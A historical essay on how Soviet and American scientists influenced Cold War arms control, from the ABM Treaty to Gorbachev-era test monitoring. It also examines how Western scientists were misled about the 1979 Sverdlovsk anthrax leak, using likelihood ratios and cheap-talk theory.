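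The Americans were also pursuing a goal their government shared. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), members of the group met officials from the State Department and the disarmament agency on 5 December. Almost all the scientists thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviet government to agree to the official talks Washington had already proposed. In Moscow, Doty told his hosts that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, but that its members spoke as individuals.

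### From the conference table to the Kremlin

About nine observers sat silently in the back row at the Moscow meeting. They included General Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff, who handled disarmament for the Defence Ministry; another deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission; a Foreign Ministry official; and a KGB colonel who worked at the Academy. The National Security Archive also lists Sergei Sokolov, a first deputy defence minister, though the American record gives only the surname, which is one of the most common in Russia. These observers could also carry the argument to the government, so it did not depend on Millionshchikov alone.

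Foreign arguments could also reach Soviet leaders through eavesdropping. At some of the group's later meetings in Moscow, all the Soviet members would leave to attend to other business while the Americans went on talking. Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Velikhov assured them no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them. Pavlichenko, the KGB man in the Pugwash delegations, was another possible route, and Evangelista argues that he could have reported directly to the top leadership.

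Scientists also had personal and institutional ties to Party leader Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to members of the commission that prepared arms control policy. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, who was due to give the American visitors lunch in December 1967, later argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet missile forces. He had presumably discussed arms control with colleagues from Pugwash. But this is only one recorded case, on a related question, and historians have found very little direct evidence that scientists urged the leaders to limit missile defences.

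Some of that gap comes from secrecy, because advice to Soviet leaders often left no public trace. The lack of archival records therefore does not show that nobody gave such advice, but it makes the argument depend heavily on participants' memories. The notes to Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cite interviews with Ruina in 1988, Velikhov in 1992 and Doty in 1993. All three had reason to be proud of the outcome, and they were recalling events of the 1960s two to three decades later.

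Millionshchikov gave his assessment much closer to the time, in a draft report to the Academy's Presidium dated 24 September 1972, four months after the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. Evangelista (2023) quotes the report in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov wrote that governments had later examined several Pugwash proposals and used them to work out agreements. He listed six treaties, including the ABM Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought the meetings mattered because they brought together people who knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the responsible parts of their governments.

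This is valuable evidence that a Soviet insider saw himself as a channel, but weaker evidence that the channel worked, because Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash Committee and was judging the record of a movement he helped to lead. Finding a treaty's ideas in earlier Pugwash reports is also weak evidence of influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987) observes that any idea that later became the basis of a treaty can normally be found in such a report, but this is what we would expect if the scientists discussed nearly every proposal.

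In 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues to ask for help against President Reagan's new missile defence programme. They recalled that American physicists had played a key part in convincing senior Soviet physicists, in the late 1960s, that missile defences were futile and counterproductive. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes the letter, which von Hippel received as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet scientists had a reason to flatter the Americans, but they still volunteered that foreigners had influenced their senior colleagues, which Soviet institutions did not often admit.

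### Would Moscow have signed anyway?

Adler and Evangelista both think ideas mattered, but they disagree about who brought them to Soviet leaders. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler gives priority to the American government's choice of these ideas, so Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from McNamara and the American delegation, with Pugwash as one route among several. Evangelista gives more weight to Soviet scientists whom the leaders respected and could consult in private. A Soviet leader had less reason to suspect the vice president of his own Academy of Sciences than an American defence secretary, whose advice to leave Moscow undefended gave him good reason for suspicion.

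Kubbig (1998) makes smaller claims for the scientists. Drawing on sources not systematically evaluated before, he describes them as icebreakers during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. He finds that Pugwash was historically important as a forum for communication but had clear limitations. Such a forum could have kept the two sides talking without being the reason they eventually agreed.

Other explanations do not depend on the scientists. By the early 1970s Soviet missile defence had gone badly, and internal government assessments were pessimistic. If the leaders had concluded that no defence would work, they would lose almost nothing by trading it away. Both Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success. Evangelista himself lists other influences on cooperation, including the cost of the arms race, the memory of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. In December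 1967 Doty told the Moscow meeting that American missile numbers had levelled off while the Soviet Union was expanding rapidly. A limit on defences looked much better to Soviet leaders once their country had caught up.

The Americans also had something to trade. In its introduction to a collection of records on the treaty, the National Security Archive writes that President Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could help check the growth of Soviet missile forces. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain how the negotiations began or how they went. In his view, the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, fearing that such challenges might make war between them more likely.

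The terms of the treaty also look like the product of a bargain. Each side could defend one area around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. This let the Soviet Union keep its defence of Moscow and the United States continue building a defence for its missiles. A negotiator who strictly followed the scientists' argument would have objected most to defending a city, because this weakens the other side's threat to retaliate. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each, which again left Moscow's defence in place.

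Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. In one, all of the leaders' technical advisers had lost faith in missile defence, and the leaders would have agreed to limits whatever they thought about stability. In the other, Evangelista's view, enough misplaced optimism remained that the leaders needed the scientists' warnings to agree to limits. She accepts that the Soviet government used the language of strategic stability in public and in private, but notes that it may have done so because the Americans expected it.

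The timing favours a mixed explanation. If slow persuasion since 1964 had been enough, Kosygin would probably not have answered as he did in June 1967. The Soviet agenda of that December came soon after the American decision to build a missile defence, and in the summer of 1968 Moscow agreed in principle to official talks. Fear of an American defence that Soviet engineers might not have been able to match explains this sequence better than persuasion alone. But leaders who had called missile defence moral then needed a respectable reason to limit it, and their own scientists already had one. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to accept and may have brought it about sooner, but the evidence does not show that it would have failed without them.

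By 1983, sixteen years after Glassboro, the American argument of 1964 had become the official Soviet position. When Reagan announced his missile defence programme that year, Soviet leaders at once accused him of seeking the ability to strike first and escape retaliation. Podvig (2013) points out that this accusation matched the understanding of attack and defence that then prevailed in both countries.

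### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Committee of Soviet Scientists, which Velikhov chaired, sent the 1983 letter, and only the Federation of American Scientists answered it directly. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had founded the committee to educate a new generation, including himself, and to restart the old discussion with the roles reversed. Soviet scientists would now try to persuade the American government through American scientists.

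Velikhov was unusually well placed to carry foreign arguments to Soviet leaders. His research on powerful lasers brought him into contact with the weapons industries, and Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, put him on working groups of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. In early 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Garwin at meetings between CISAC and its Soviet counterpart. That August the Soviet government stopped testing such weapons and proposed a draft treaty that drew substantially on a model by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Von Hippel believes the discussions helped persuade the Soviet government, so the channel was already open before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985.

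Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was a halt to nuclear tests, which he announced on 30 July 1985 and offered to extend if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to test new warheads and, it said, nobody could verify a halt. In the test ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963, Moscow had refused to accept as many monitoring stations and inspections as Washington wanted, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

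In the autumn of 1985, on a bus in Copenhagen after a conference, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private foreign group might monitor the Soviet test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had been considering a similar idea. Von Hippel has since wondered whether Kokoshin, Velikhov's deputy, had passed Cochran's idea on to Velikhov. But Cochran remembers pitching it to Kokoshin at a conference in Virginia in March 1986, months after the conversation in Copenhagen. Unless there was an earlier contact, Velikhov and Cochran probably reached the idea separately.

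Cochran first tried official routes, writing to Reagan and Gorbachev in early 1986. He was ready to give up when he learned that the Soviet Foreign Ministry found the proposal unacceptable, but Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, advised him to try the Academy instead. At the Virginia conference, Sagdeev and the rest of the Soviet delegation liked the plan.

Von Hippel dealt with both institutions in Moscow that April. He accompanied a group of foreign legislators to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who served tea and cookies, listened to a statement and replied politely. Von Hippel could not tell whether the meeting had accomplished anything. He then took the group to Velikhov, whose first question was "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the conversation they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

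The workshop considered three plans for monitoring. Only the NRDC's could start at once, because one of the others required the Reagan administration to join the test halt and the other needed support from the American government. The NRDC signed an agreement with the Academy for three stations around the main test site in each country. In July, American seismologists with 20 tons of equipment began recording about 100 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

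Velikhov's rank mattered at each stage. As a vice president of the Academy, he could invite foreigners and arrange an agreement with them, bypassing the Foreign Ministry. As one of Gorbachev's advisers, he could defend the project to the Soviet leadership. When Gorbachev had him brief the Politburo, many members disliked letting foreigners in while the United States offered nothing in return. Gorbachev asked whether the work should go ahead, and Velikhov, by his own account, apologized and told him that the NRDC was already there.

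The story probably makes Velikhov sound bolder than he was. A foreign team could hardly have brought 20 tons of equipment into a closed military region without permission from someone above the Academy, and Gorbachev may have been glad to present his colleagues with something already done. But speed clearly helped, because opponents in the Politburo would have found it easier to block a plan than to expel a team already at work. Velikhov had urged the Americans to come back quickly while they had the chance, and they returned to Moscow about a month after the agreement.

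### Missile cuts and the dispute over Star Wars

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars, meant that the Soviet Union had to decide whether to build something similar and whether to refuse cuts in missiles until the United States limited the programme.

The scientists could offer professional advice on whether to build a rival system. In 1983 Velikhov, an expert on high-power lasers, led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. A year later, Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a group that recommended an "asymmetric response" of countermeasures, which would cost far less than copying SDI. Garwin had taught the Soviet scientists a good deal about the weaknesses of the American designs, such as the vulnerability of large laser stations in orbit. In September 1985 Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in *Time* magazine, and later announced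 that the Soviet Union would respond asymmetrically.

When the committee published its analysis as a book in 1986, some Soviet citizens demanded that the state prosecute its members for revealing how the country would defeat SDI. The government ignored them. The book had its main effect in Moscow. It was partly meant to influence the American debate, but von Hippel judged its direct effect there negligible.

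That effect was slower than Gorbachev's words suggest. Von Hippel writes that most of the Soviet programmes were phased out over the next two years. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, objects that von Hippel understates a large Soviet effort. He points to Polyus, an 80-ton spacecraft launched in May 1987 as a test of a laser battle station. Polyus failed to reach orbit and was apparently a mock-up without a working laser. But it was launched 20 months after the *Time* interview, so Gorbachev's agreement with his physicists had not been enough to stop the weapons industries' work.

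The second problem blocked negotiations until 1987. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in missiles only if the United States kept SDI within the ABM Treaty, and Reagan would not promise to do so. In Moscow in April 1985, Soviet listeners had told Stone that there could be no disarmament if SDI went ahead. Stone replied that they had it the wrong way round and that "if both sides go ahead with disarmament, there can be no Star Wars", because Congress would not pay for a defence against a shrinking threat. He proposed that Moscow agree to the cuts and simply declare that it would withdraw if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

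Andrei Sakharov reached a similar view while exiled in Gorky. Gorbachev released him in December 1986, and in February 1987 Sakharov spoke at a scientists' forum that Velikhov had organised in Moscow. The state had never sent him abroad as a delegate, but he now told an international audience that SDI would fail on its own and that the Soviet Union should stop tying missile cuts to it. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* notes that the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

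The Soviet position changed two weeks after Sakharov's speech, too soon to credit the speech alone. Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged the same separation in a memo that month. SDI had also become less frightening, since American physicists had attacked its feasibility and an increasingly sceptical Congress had confined it to research and development. Stone had been making his case for almost two years before the change. Sakharov gave the policy a respected public defender when the leaders were already close to adopting it.

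The separation was also incomplete, since it applied at first only to medium-range missiles. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told the United Nations that the superpowers might cut strategic weapons by half, provided they preserved the ABM Treaty. An unnamed Soviet official told NBC News that Moscow would treat SDI as a separate issue but cancel an agreement on long-range missiles if SDI went too far. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this was Stone's formula. When the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991, the Soviet government declared that it might withdraw if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

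That resemblance is good evidence that Soviet officials knew the proposal, because its combination of cuts and a unilateral warning was fairly distinctive. A more technical idea from the same organisation appeared just as clearly in the Soviet position. John Pike, its space policy analyst, had suggested limiting the brightness of lasers and the size of mirrors, so that the two sides could agree on what counted as a missile defence test. A workshop at the Moscow forum discussed such limits in February, and by September Soviet negotiators had handed the Americans a list of them. No agreement on these limits followed.

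Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses official Soviet documents to argue that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control, although Moscow took it seriously. This weakens the popular claim that Reagan's programme forced Gorbachev to negotiate. It fits the view that Soviet leaders had partly created the obstacle of the SDI dispute themselves and could remove it once they stopped fearing the programme. Scientists were well placed to tell them that they did not need to fear it.

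### Who was using whom

Some foreign arguments reached Gorbachev because people close to him wanted them to. A group of West European analysts had worked out, partly in Pugwash workshops, how armies might be rebuilt for defence with far fewer tanks. Kokoshin had joined the discussions and favoured the idea. At the forum of February 1987, he rode with von Hippel to a session that Gorbachev attended and made sure that von Hippel mentioned the idea in his speech. He then urged von Hippel and three of the Europeans to write to Gorbachev, which they did in October. Gorbachev replied within about a month that their proposals were very close to his own thinking.

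Von Hippel knew that Soviet reformers were using him to lend foreign support to their proposals. He suspected that the Federation of American Scientists' grand name made him more useful because it sounded as if he spoke for every scientist in America. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Von Hippel thinks the letter and the earlier discussions probably helped provide the intellectual basis for that decision. They may equally have helped Kokoshin win an argument he was already making at home.

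This makes it harder to measure foreign influence by comparing a proposal with the policy that followed. If a reformer asks a foreigner to recommend the reformer's own plan, and the plan becomes policy, the two will match perfectly. The European analysts did develop the idea before Gorbachev adopted it, so it had foreign origins. But once Kokoshin had taken it up, the letter served more to support an insider's case than to inform the leader. An insider could ask for such help in good faith, and the foreigners who agreed to give it lost nothing.

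### Hard to enter, quick to act

Evangelista argues that the scientists succeeded in the 1980s because the Soviet state was both closed and centralised. Foreigners had no parliament to lobby and no free press to write for, and a ministry could end a proposal by ignoring it. They needed an insider like Velikhov, and there were few such people. But once the leader accepted an idea, it met fewer obstacles, because he could overrule ministries that disliked it.

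The seismic project shows the contrast with the United States. Cochran's team brought its first results home in the summer of 1986, and Congressman Edward Markey soon showed the House of Representatives a recording from Kazakhstan. The House passed a resolution in favour of a joint test halt, but the Reagan and Bush administrations resisted, and the United States stopped testing only in 1992, after Congress put the requirement into a spending bill. In Moscow, the Foreign Ministry opposed the project and the Politburo had doubts, but American instruments were running within two months of the workshop.

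After 1989 the Soviet political system opened up, and the same disarmament advocates became freer to campaign but less effective. In Evangelista's account, the opening also made it harder to turn a favoured policy into government action, because the leader's approval no longer settled the matter. This is his paradox of state strength. It suggests that a foreigner who can easily speak to many officials may have less influence than one who knows a single adviser to a powerful leader.

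The argument depends on the leader as much as on the structure. Velikhov had access to every leader from Brezhnev onwards, and the state was at least as centralised in 1980 as in 1986, yet only Gorbachev let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. He already wanted to end the arms race before they arrived. A different general secretary could have used the same institutions to keep foreigners out. Quick decisions also did not always last. The test halt ended in February 1987, when the Soviet Union resumed underground explosions after waiting 18 months for the Americans to stop testing too.

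Centralisation also let mistakes reach Soviet leaders. In 1987 the director of an Academy institute told Velikhov that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away by finding traces of radioactive argon in the air. If true, this would have solved a serious problem in the negotiations over cruise missiles at sea. Sagdeev wanted to calculate first whether the signal would stand out from natural radiation. Velikhov agreed, but said that in his excitement he had already told Gorbachev.

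Gorbachev announced the discovery to the world, and officials ordered a large national programme to demonstrate it. Several senior scientists, including the director of a nuclear weapons laboratory, signed a letter explaining that the method could not work. Sagdeev believes the bureaucracy kept the letter from Gorbachev. In 1989 Soviet and American teams tested several detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The argon system failed, although a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up a warhead from 70 metres away. Velikhov's access had brought the unchecked claim to Gorbachev within weeks, but the scientists who tried to correct it had to go through the usual channels.

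## False assurances, and how much a participant's statement should count

Velikhov passed on the argon claim because he believed it. Some of the Soviet physicians who visited the United States in April 1988 may also have believed what they said. They told American scientists that contaminated meat had caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk nine years earlier, when in fact spores had escaped from a military biological facility. Pugwash's secretary-general helped arrange the first meeting about the outbreak, and CISAC took part in the second. Some of the best-qualified scientists in the West found the false account convincing.

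### The outbreak and the official explanation

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of sheep, cattle and other grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin from infected animals, through the gut from infected meat, or through the lungs from airborne spores. The gut and lung forms are usually fatal without treatment.

On 4 April 1979, the first patients reached hospitals in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million just east of the Urals. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, arrived from Moscow two days later and provisionally diagnosed anthrax on 7 April. Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy health minister, followed and took charge. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' families and vaccinated about 47,000 people. Posters warned residents against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints south of the city confiscated and burned it. Local medical officials later told American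 researchers that the KGB had taken the hospital records.

In January 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt reported that an explosion at a military site in Sverdlovsk had released a cloud of bacteria and killed about a thousand people. If the site was developing biological weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The American embassy asked for an explanation in March. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from sick animals, sold against veterinary rules. Two months later Nikiforov and Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, an epidemiologist, gave the same explanation in a Soviet medical journal without mentioning any deaths.

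American intelligence agencies did not believe the Soviet explanation. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how analysts re-examined satellite images from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the military site. The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he doubted the analysts' conclusion. Textbooks gave an incubation period of about a week, but people had kept falling ill for six weeks, which suggested that the source was meat kept in refrigerators rather than a cloud that passed in a day. An American physicist who had worked in the city from mid-April had noticed nothing unusual.

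Meselson, interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, recalled deciding that he had to go and look. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists requests to visit from 1983 onwards and a Soviet refusal in May 1986.

### The physicians' account

That summer, after Martin Kaplan, Pugwash's secretary-general, passed on a new request, Soviet officials invited Meselson to Moscow, though not to Sverdlovsk. He spent three days with Burgasov, Nikiforov, Bezdenezhnykh and Olga Yampolskaya, a doctor who had treated the victims in intensive care. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account. They said that a plant at Aramil, near Sverdlovsk, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal. Farmers had bought it as a feed supplement, their animals had caught anthrax, and some owners had slaughtered the sick animals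 and sold the meat privately. The physicians counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said that all 64 people who died had the intestinal form.

In October a CISAC group that included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine, came to Moscow for talks on biological weapons. A representative of the Soviet Defence Ministry sat silently through the whole meeting, and the hosts filmed it. The Americans questioned Nikiforov and Yampolskaya at length. Lederberg (1986) wrote two days later that he had "very little doubt" they were describing their own experience of intestinal anthrax. An unsigned memo from later that month, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), is apparently also his. It calls the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advises Washington to stop citing the outbreak as evidence of a treaty violation but keep pressing Moscow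 about the military site.

Burgasov and Nikiforov then spent a week in the United States in April 1988 with a colleague, V. P. Sergiev. They spoke to more than 200 specialists, some from the government, in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. Nikiforov showed colour autopsy photographs of bleeding across the surface of the intestines. To explain why only one child had fallen ill, the visitors said that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and that children ate inspected meat at school. When someone asked what the military site was for, Burgasov replied that this was a question for the Defence Ministry.

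In his report on the visit, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson judged the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He told a Senate hearing the following year that the evidence supported it. The CIA heard the same account and in May 1988 called it a continued deception. Its analysts singled out the claim that more men than women had fallen ill because men got the largest helpings and because drinking had damaged their stomachs.

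In the Statecraft interview, Meselson says that he only wrote down what the Soviets told him and should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it. But in his 1988 report he himself called the account plausible and wrote that more Soviet documents could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. He also kept asking for the evidence that would settle the matter. During the visit, he and the other participants agreed to review the autopsy material, interview survivors and compile the details of each case.

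### What the tissue and the wind showed

Boris Yeltsin, who was Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was president of Russia by 1992. In February of that year he told President Bush that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted this. CBS News reports that Russian officials later conceded that Moscow had violated the convention for 20 years. But the Russian military never accepted Yeltsin's account of Sverdlovsk, and a general in the Defence Ministry was still denying it in 1998.

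Meselson finally reached the city with a team in June 1992. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the 1979 autopsies and had already concluded that the victims had inhaled the spores. Organs and tissue from 42 victims had survived. With Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker, Abramova and Grinberg published the evidence in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993).

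*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised their findings. All 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which drain the lungs, but only nine had it in the nodes around the gut. Thirty-nine also had bleeding in the gut itself, as in Nikiforov's photographs, but in most or all of them the blood had carried the infection there from the lungs.

The team also worked out where the victims had been. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, interviewed families of the dead, working from a list of 68 names that officials had compiled from KGB records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and could place 60 of those 66 in a strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages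 where animals had died of anthrax lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The date was inferred from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve training at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening that day, and hardly ever again that month. The first people fell ill two days later. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

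| | Soviet physicians, 1986 and 1988 | Studies of 1993 and 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| Source of infection | Infected meat and animals | Airborne spores |
| Sick animals | In villages south of the city | In villages on one line from Compound 19 |
| Damaged lymph nodes | Those that drain the intestines | Those in the chest in all 42 autopsies, those around the gut in 9 |
| Victims with military links | None | Ten residents of two military compounds and five reservists |

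Much of the Soviet account was therefore accurate. The physicians' death count was nearly right, though the total remains uncertain and *The sepsis model* cites an estimate of about 100. Animals really had died of anthrax. The physicians were also right that the army had not taken over the hospital, contrary to émigrés' claims. Listeners who noticed these errors in the American version had some reason to trust the people who corrected them.

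### What the presenters knew

Yampolskaya was probably sincere. She told the CISAC group that she had not learned how the outbreak spread until August 1986, when Bezdenezhnykh explained it to Meselson in her presence. She later co-wrote both studies that disproved the official account.

Nikiforov is harder to judge. He had seen a few cases of inhalation anthrax in Albania and told Lederberg that its distinctive sign was damage to the lung tissue, which he had not found in Sverdlovsk. The 1993 study found an infected patch at the likely point of entry in the lungs in only 11 of the 42 cases, so he may have been honestly mistaken about where to look. But he attended autopsies, and although the chest nodes were damaged in every case that the pathologists later re-examined, in America he described the nodes that drain the intestines.

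He also said that the outbreak had taken on a "political coloring" for him only when Meselson came to Moscow, according to Lynn Rusten's notes for the CISAC group, *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya*. That is hard to believe, because his article supporting the official explanation had appeared in May 1980, two months after the American accusations made news around the world.

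Burgasov had run the whole response, so he had the best opportunity to learn the truth. After the meat story collapsed, he still did not accept that there had been a leak. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that he claimed the strains in Sverdlovsk occur only in Canada or South Africa. Yet he also gave Meselson's team documents on the livestock deaths, which helped them draw their line of villages.

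The military may have deceived Soviet civilians before anyone deceived the Americans. Meselson thinks the lie began at Compound 19, because its commander would not have wanted to tell Moscow that he had just killed dozens of people. Yeltsin, the most powerful civilian in the region, said the official conclusion at the time had blamed a dog. A Moscow physician who arrived in April 1979 would have found sick animals, illegal meat sales and a carelessly run bone-meal plant, and might not have looked for another cause.

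Honest error does not easily explain the physicians' statement that laboratories had found the same strain of anthrax in the bone meal, the meat and the patients. The airborne cloud may have contaminated the samples, the bone meal may have been infected by coincidence, or somebody may have invented the result. The 1994 study does not establish which explanation is correct.

The Soviet government also prepared the lectures, whatever each lecturer believed. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988) reports that in August 1988 a Foreign Ministry official handed over a 21-page paper by Bezdenezhnykh, Burgasov and Nikiforov and said the government had used it as background material before the April lectures. A government doing this does best to send speakers who believe the story, since they can answer unexpected questions without lying. The physicians who had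 treated the patients were ideal, and the government did not need to tell them about the leak.

### What the listeners could have checked

The Americans did not have the tissue and could not visit Sverdlovsk, which was closed to most foreigners. They could still have tested parts of the account from home.

The main argument against an airborne cloud was that cases kept appearing over a long period. But experiments on monkeys, published in the 1950s and 1960s, had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. The scientists who relied on the textbook incubation period of about a week had overlooked or forgotten this work.

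A map would have helped as well. Meselson noticed in 1980 that four of the villages in a Soviet veterinary article lay on a straight line, and thought a main road might explain it. The physicians later told him almost a third of the intestinal cases came from one ceramics factory in the south of the city. American intelligence knew the factory was close to Compound 19. The wind records his team eventually used came from an archive in Colorado. If the archive already held them in the 1980s, someone could have looked for a day just before 4 April when the wind blew from the compound towards the factory and the villages. Finding one would have made the meat story look much less likely, though it would not have proved a leak.

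The listeners could also have asked for all the autopsy results instead of the photographs that Nikiforov had selected. The State Department complained in 1986 that Meselson had not asked his hosts the "tough questions". But he had reasons to distrust the American case. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and he had helped show that the evidence was unsound.

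### How much a denial is worth

The Sverdlovsk case shows why a listener needs to ask how probable a statement would be if it were false, as well as how probable it would be if it were true. The likelihood ratio compares the two. To use it, a listener first expresses an initial belief as odds, so that a 50 per cent chance becomes odds of 1 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

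The probabilities in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks it 50 per cent likely that there was a leak. If there was no leak, the Soviet delegation will certainly deny one. If there was a leak, the delegation will still deny it with probability 0.95, because the state chose the speakers and approved the account. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 1.0, or 0.95. After the denial, the odds of a leak are 0.95 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49 per cent, about one percentage point lower than before.

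Repeating the denial adds little. If five physicians had made up their minds independently, the ratio would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77, and the estimate would fall to 44 per cent. But if all five rely on the same official investigation, or follow the same instruction, their denials count as one and the estimate stays at about 49 per cent.

A disclosure against the official line can have a much larger effect. Suppose one of the physicians says over dinner that several victims had been training at the army base. If the probability of such a remark is 0.2 with a leak and 0.02 without one, the remark is ten times more likely with a leak. The odds become 10 to 1, and the estimate rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. A more sceptical listener, who started at 10 per cent, would reach only about 53 per cent. Such differences in starting estimates are one reason why Meselson and the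 CIA could hear the same lectures and disagree.

Nikiforov's photographs were genuine, but they were worth about as much as a denial, because inhaled anthrax also causes bleeding in the gut. Of the 42 autopsied people who had inhaled the spores, 39 had such bleeding, or 93 per cent. If every victim of intestinal anthrax has it too, a photograph of gut bleeding in a randomly chosen victim is about 0.93 times as likely after a leak as after an outbreak of intestinal anthrax. That lowers the estimated probability of a leak from 50 to 48 per cent. Nikiforov could also choose which victims to show, which brings the ratio even closer to 1.

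A picture of the chest nodes would have been more useful, because they were damaged in all 42 cases. If intestinal anthrax damaged them in one case out of ten, a single randomly chosen autopsy would have raised the estimate to 91 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because nobody had studied the pathology of well-documented intestinal cases. Lederberg and Meselson probably gave the lectures so much weight because the clinical detail seemed hard to invent, but the physicians had treated real anthrax patients and did not need to invent it.

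### Talk that costs nothing

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) why some statements carry so little information. They studied "cheap talk", meaning statements that a speaker can make without penalty and a listener cannot check. In their model, one person knows a fact and another has to act on it. How much the first person can credibly reveal depends on how closely the two agree about what the second should do.

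Suppose a foreign expert knows how dangerous a new weapon is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the listener considers every value equally likely. The listener wants to take precautions that match the danger, but the expert would prefer precautions 10 points weaker. If the listener believed exact figures, the expert would give one 10 points too low. The listener would expect this and correct for it, the expert would go lower still, and exact figures would lose their meaning.

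The expert can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 70. The listener then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 85 or 35. If the danger is exactly 70, the expert wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so the expert has no preference between the two messages. Above 70 the expert prefers the higher response, and below 70 the lower one, so the expert has no reason to lie. But if the expert wants precautions at least 25 points weaker than the listener does, the listener can't trust any message and learns nothing.

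The Soviet government wanted Americans to believe there had been no leak, whether or not there had been one, so under the strict theory its denial carried no information. The figure of 0.95 gives the denial slightly more weight, because it allows for a small chance that somebody would tell the truth.

Talk can still be informative when interests overlap. Neither side in the nuclear dialogues wanted to start a war by accident, so each had some reason to be honest about which actions it would find alarming. But each also had a reason to exaggerate, to discourage the other from taking those actions. The other side may therefore have reason to believe a vague warning but not a precise threshold.

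The model also leaves out two features of the Sverdlovsk case. Crawford and Sobel assume that the speaker knows the truth, which Yampolskaya probably did not, and that the listener cannot check what the speaker says. A claim about a tissue sample or a wind record is not cheap talk, because the listener can expose it if it is false.

### Testing a statement

Participants can rarely estimate these probabilities exactly, but they can look for signs that a statement would be harder to make if it were false.

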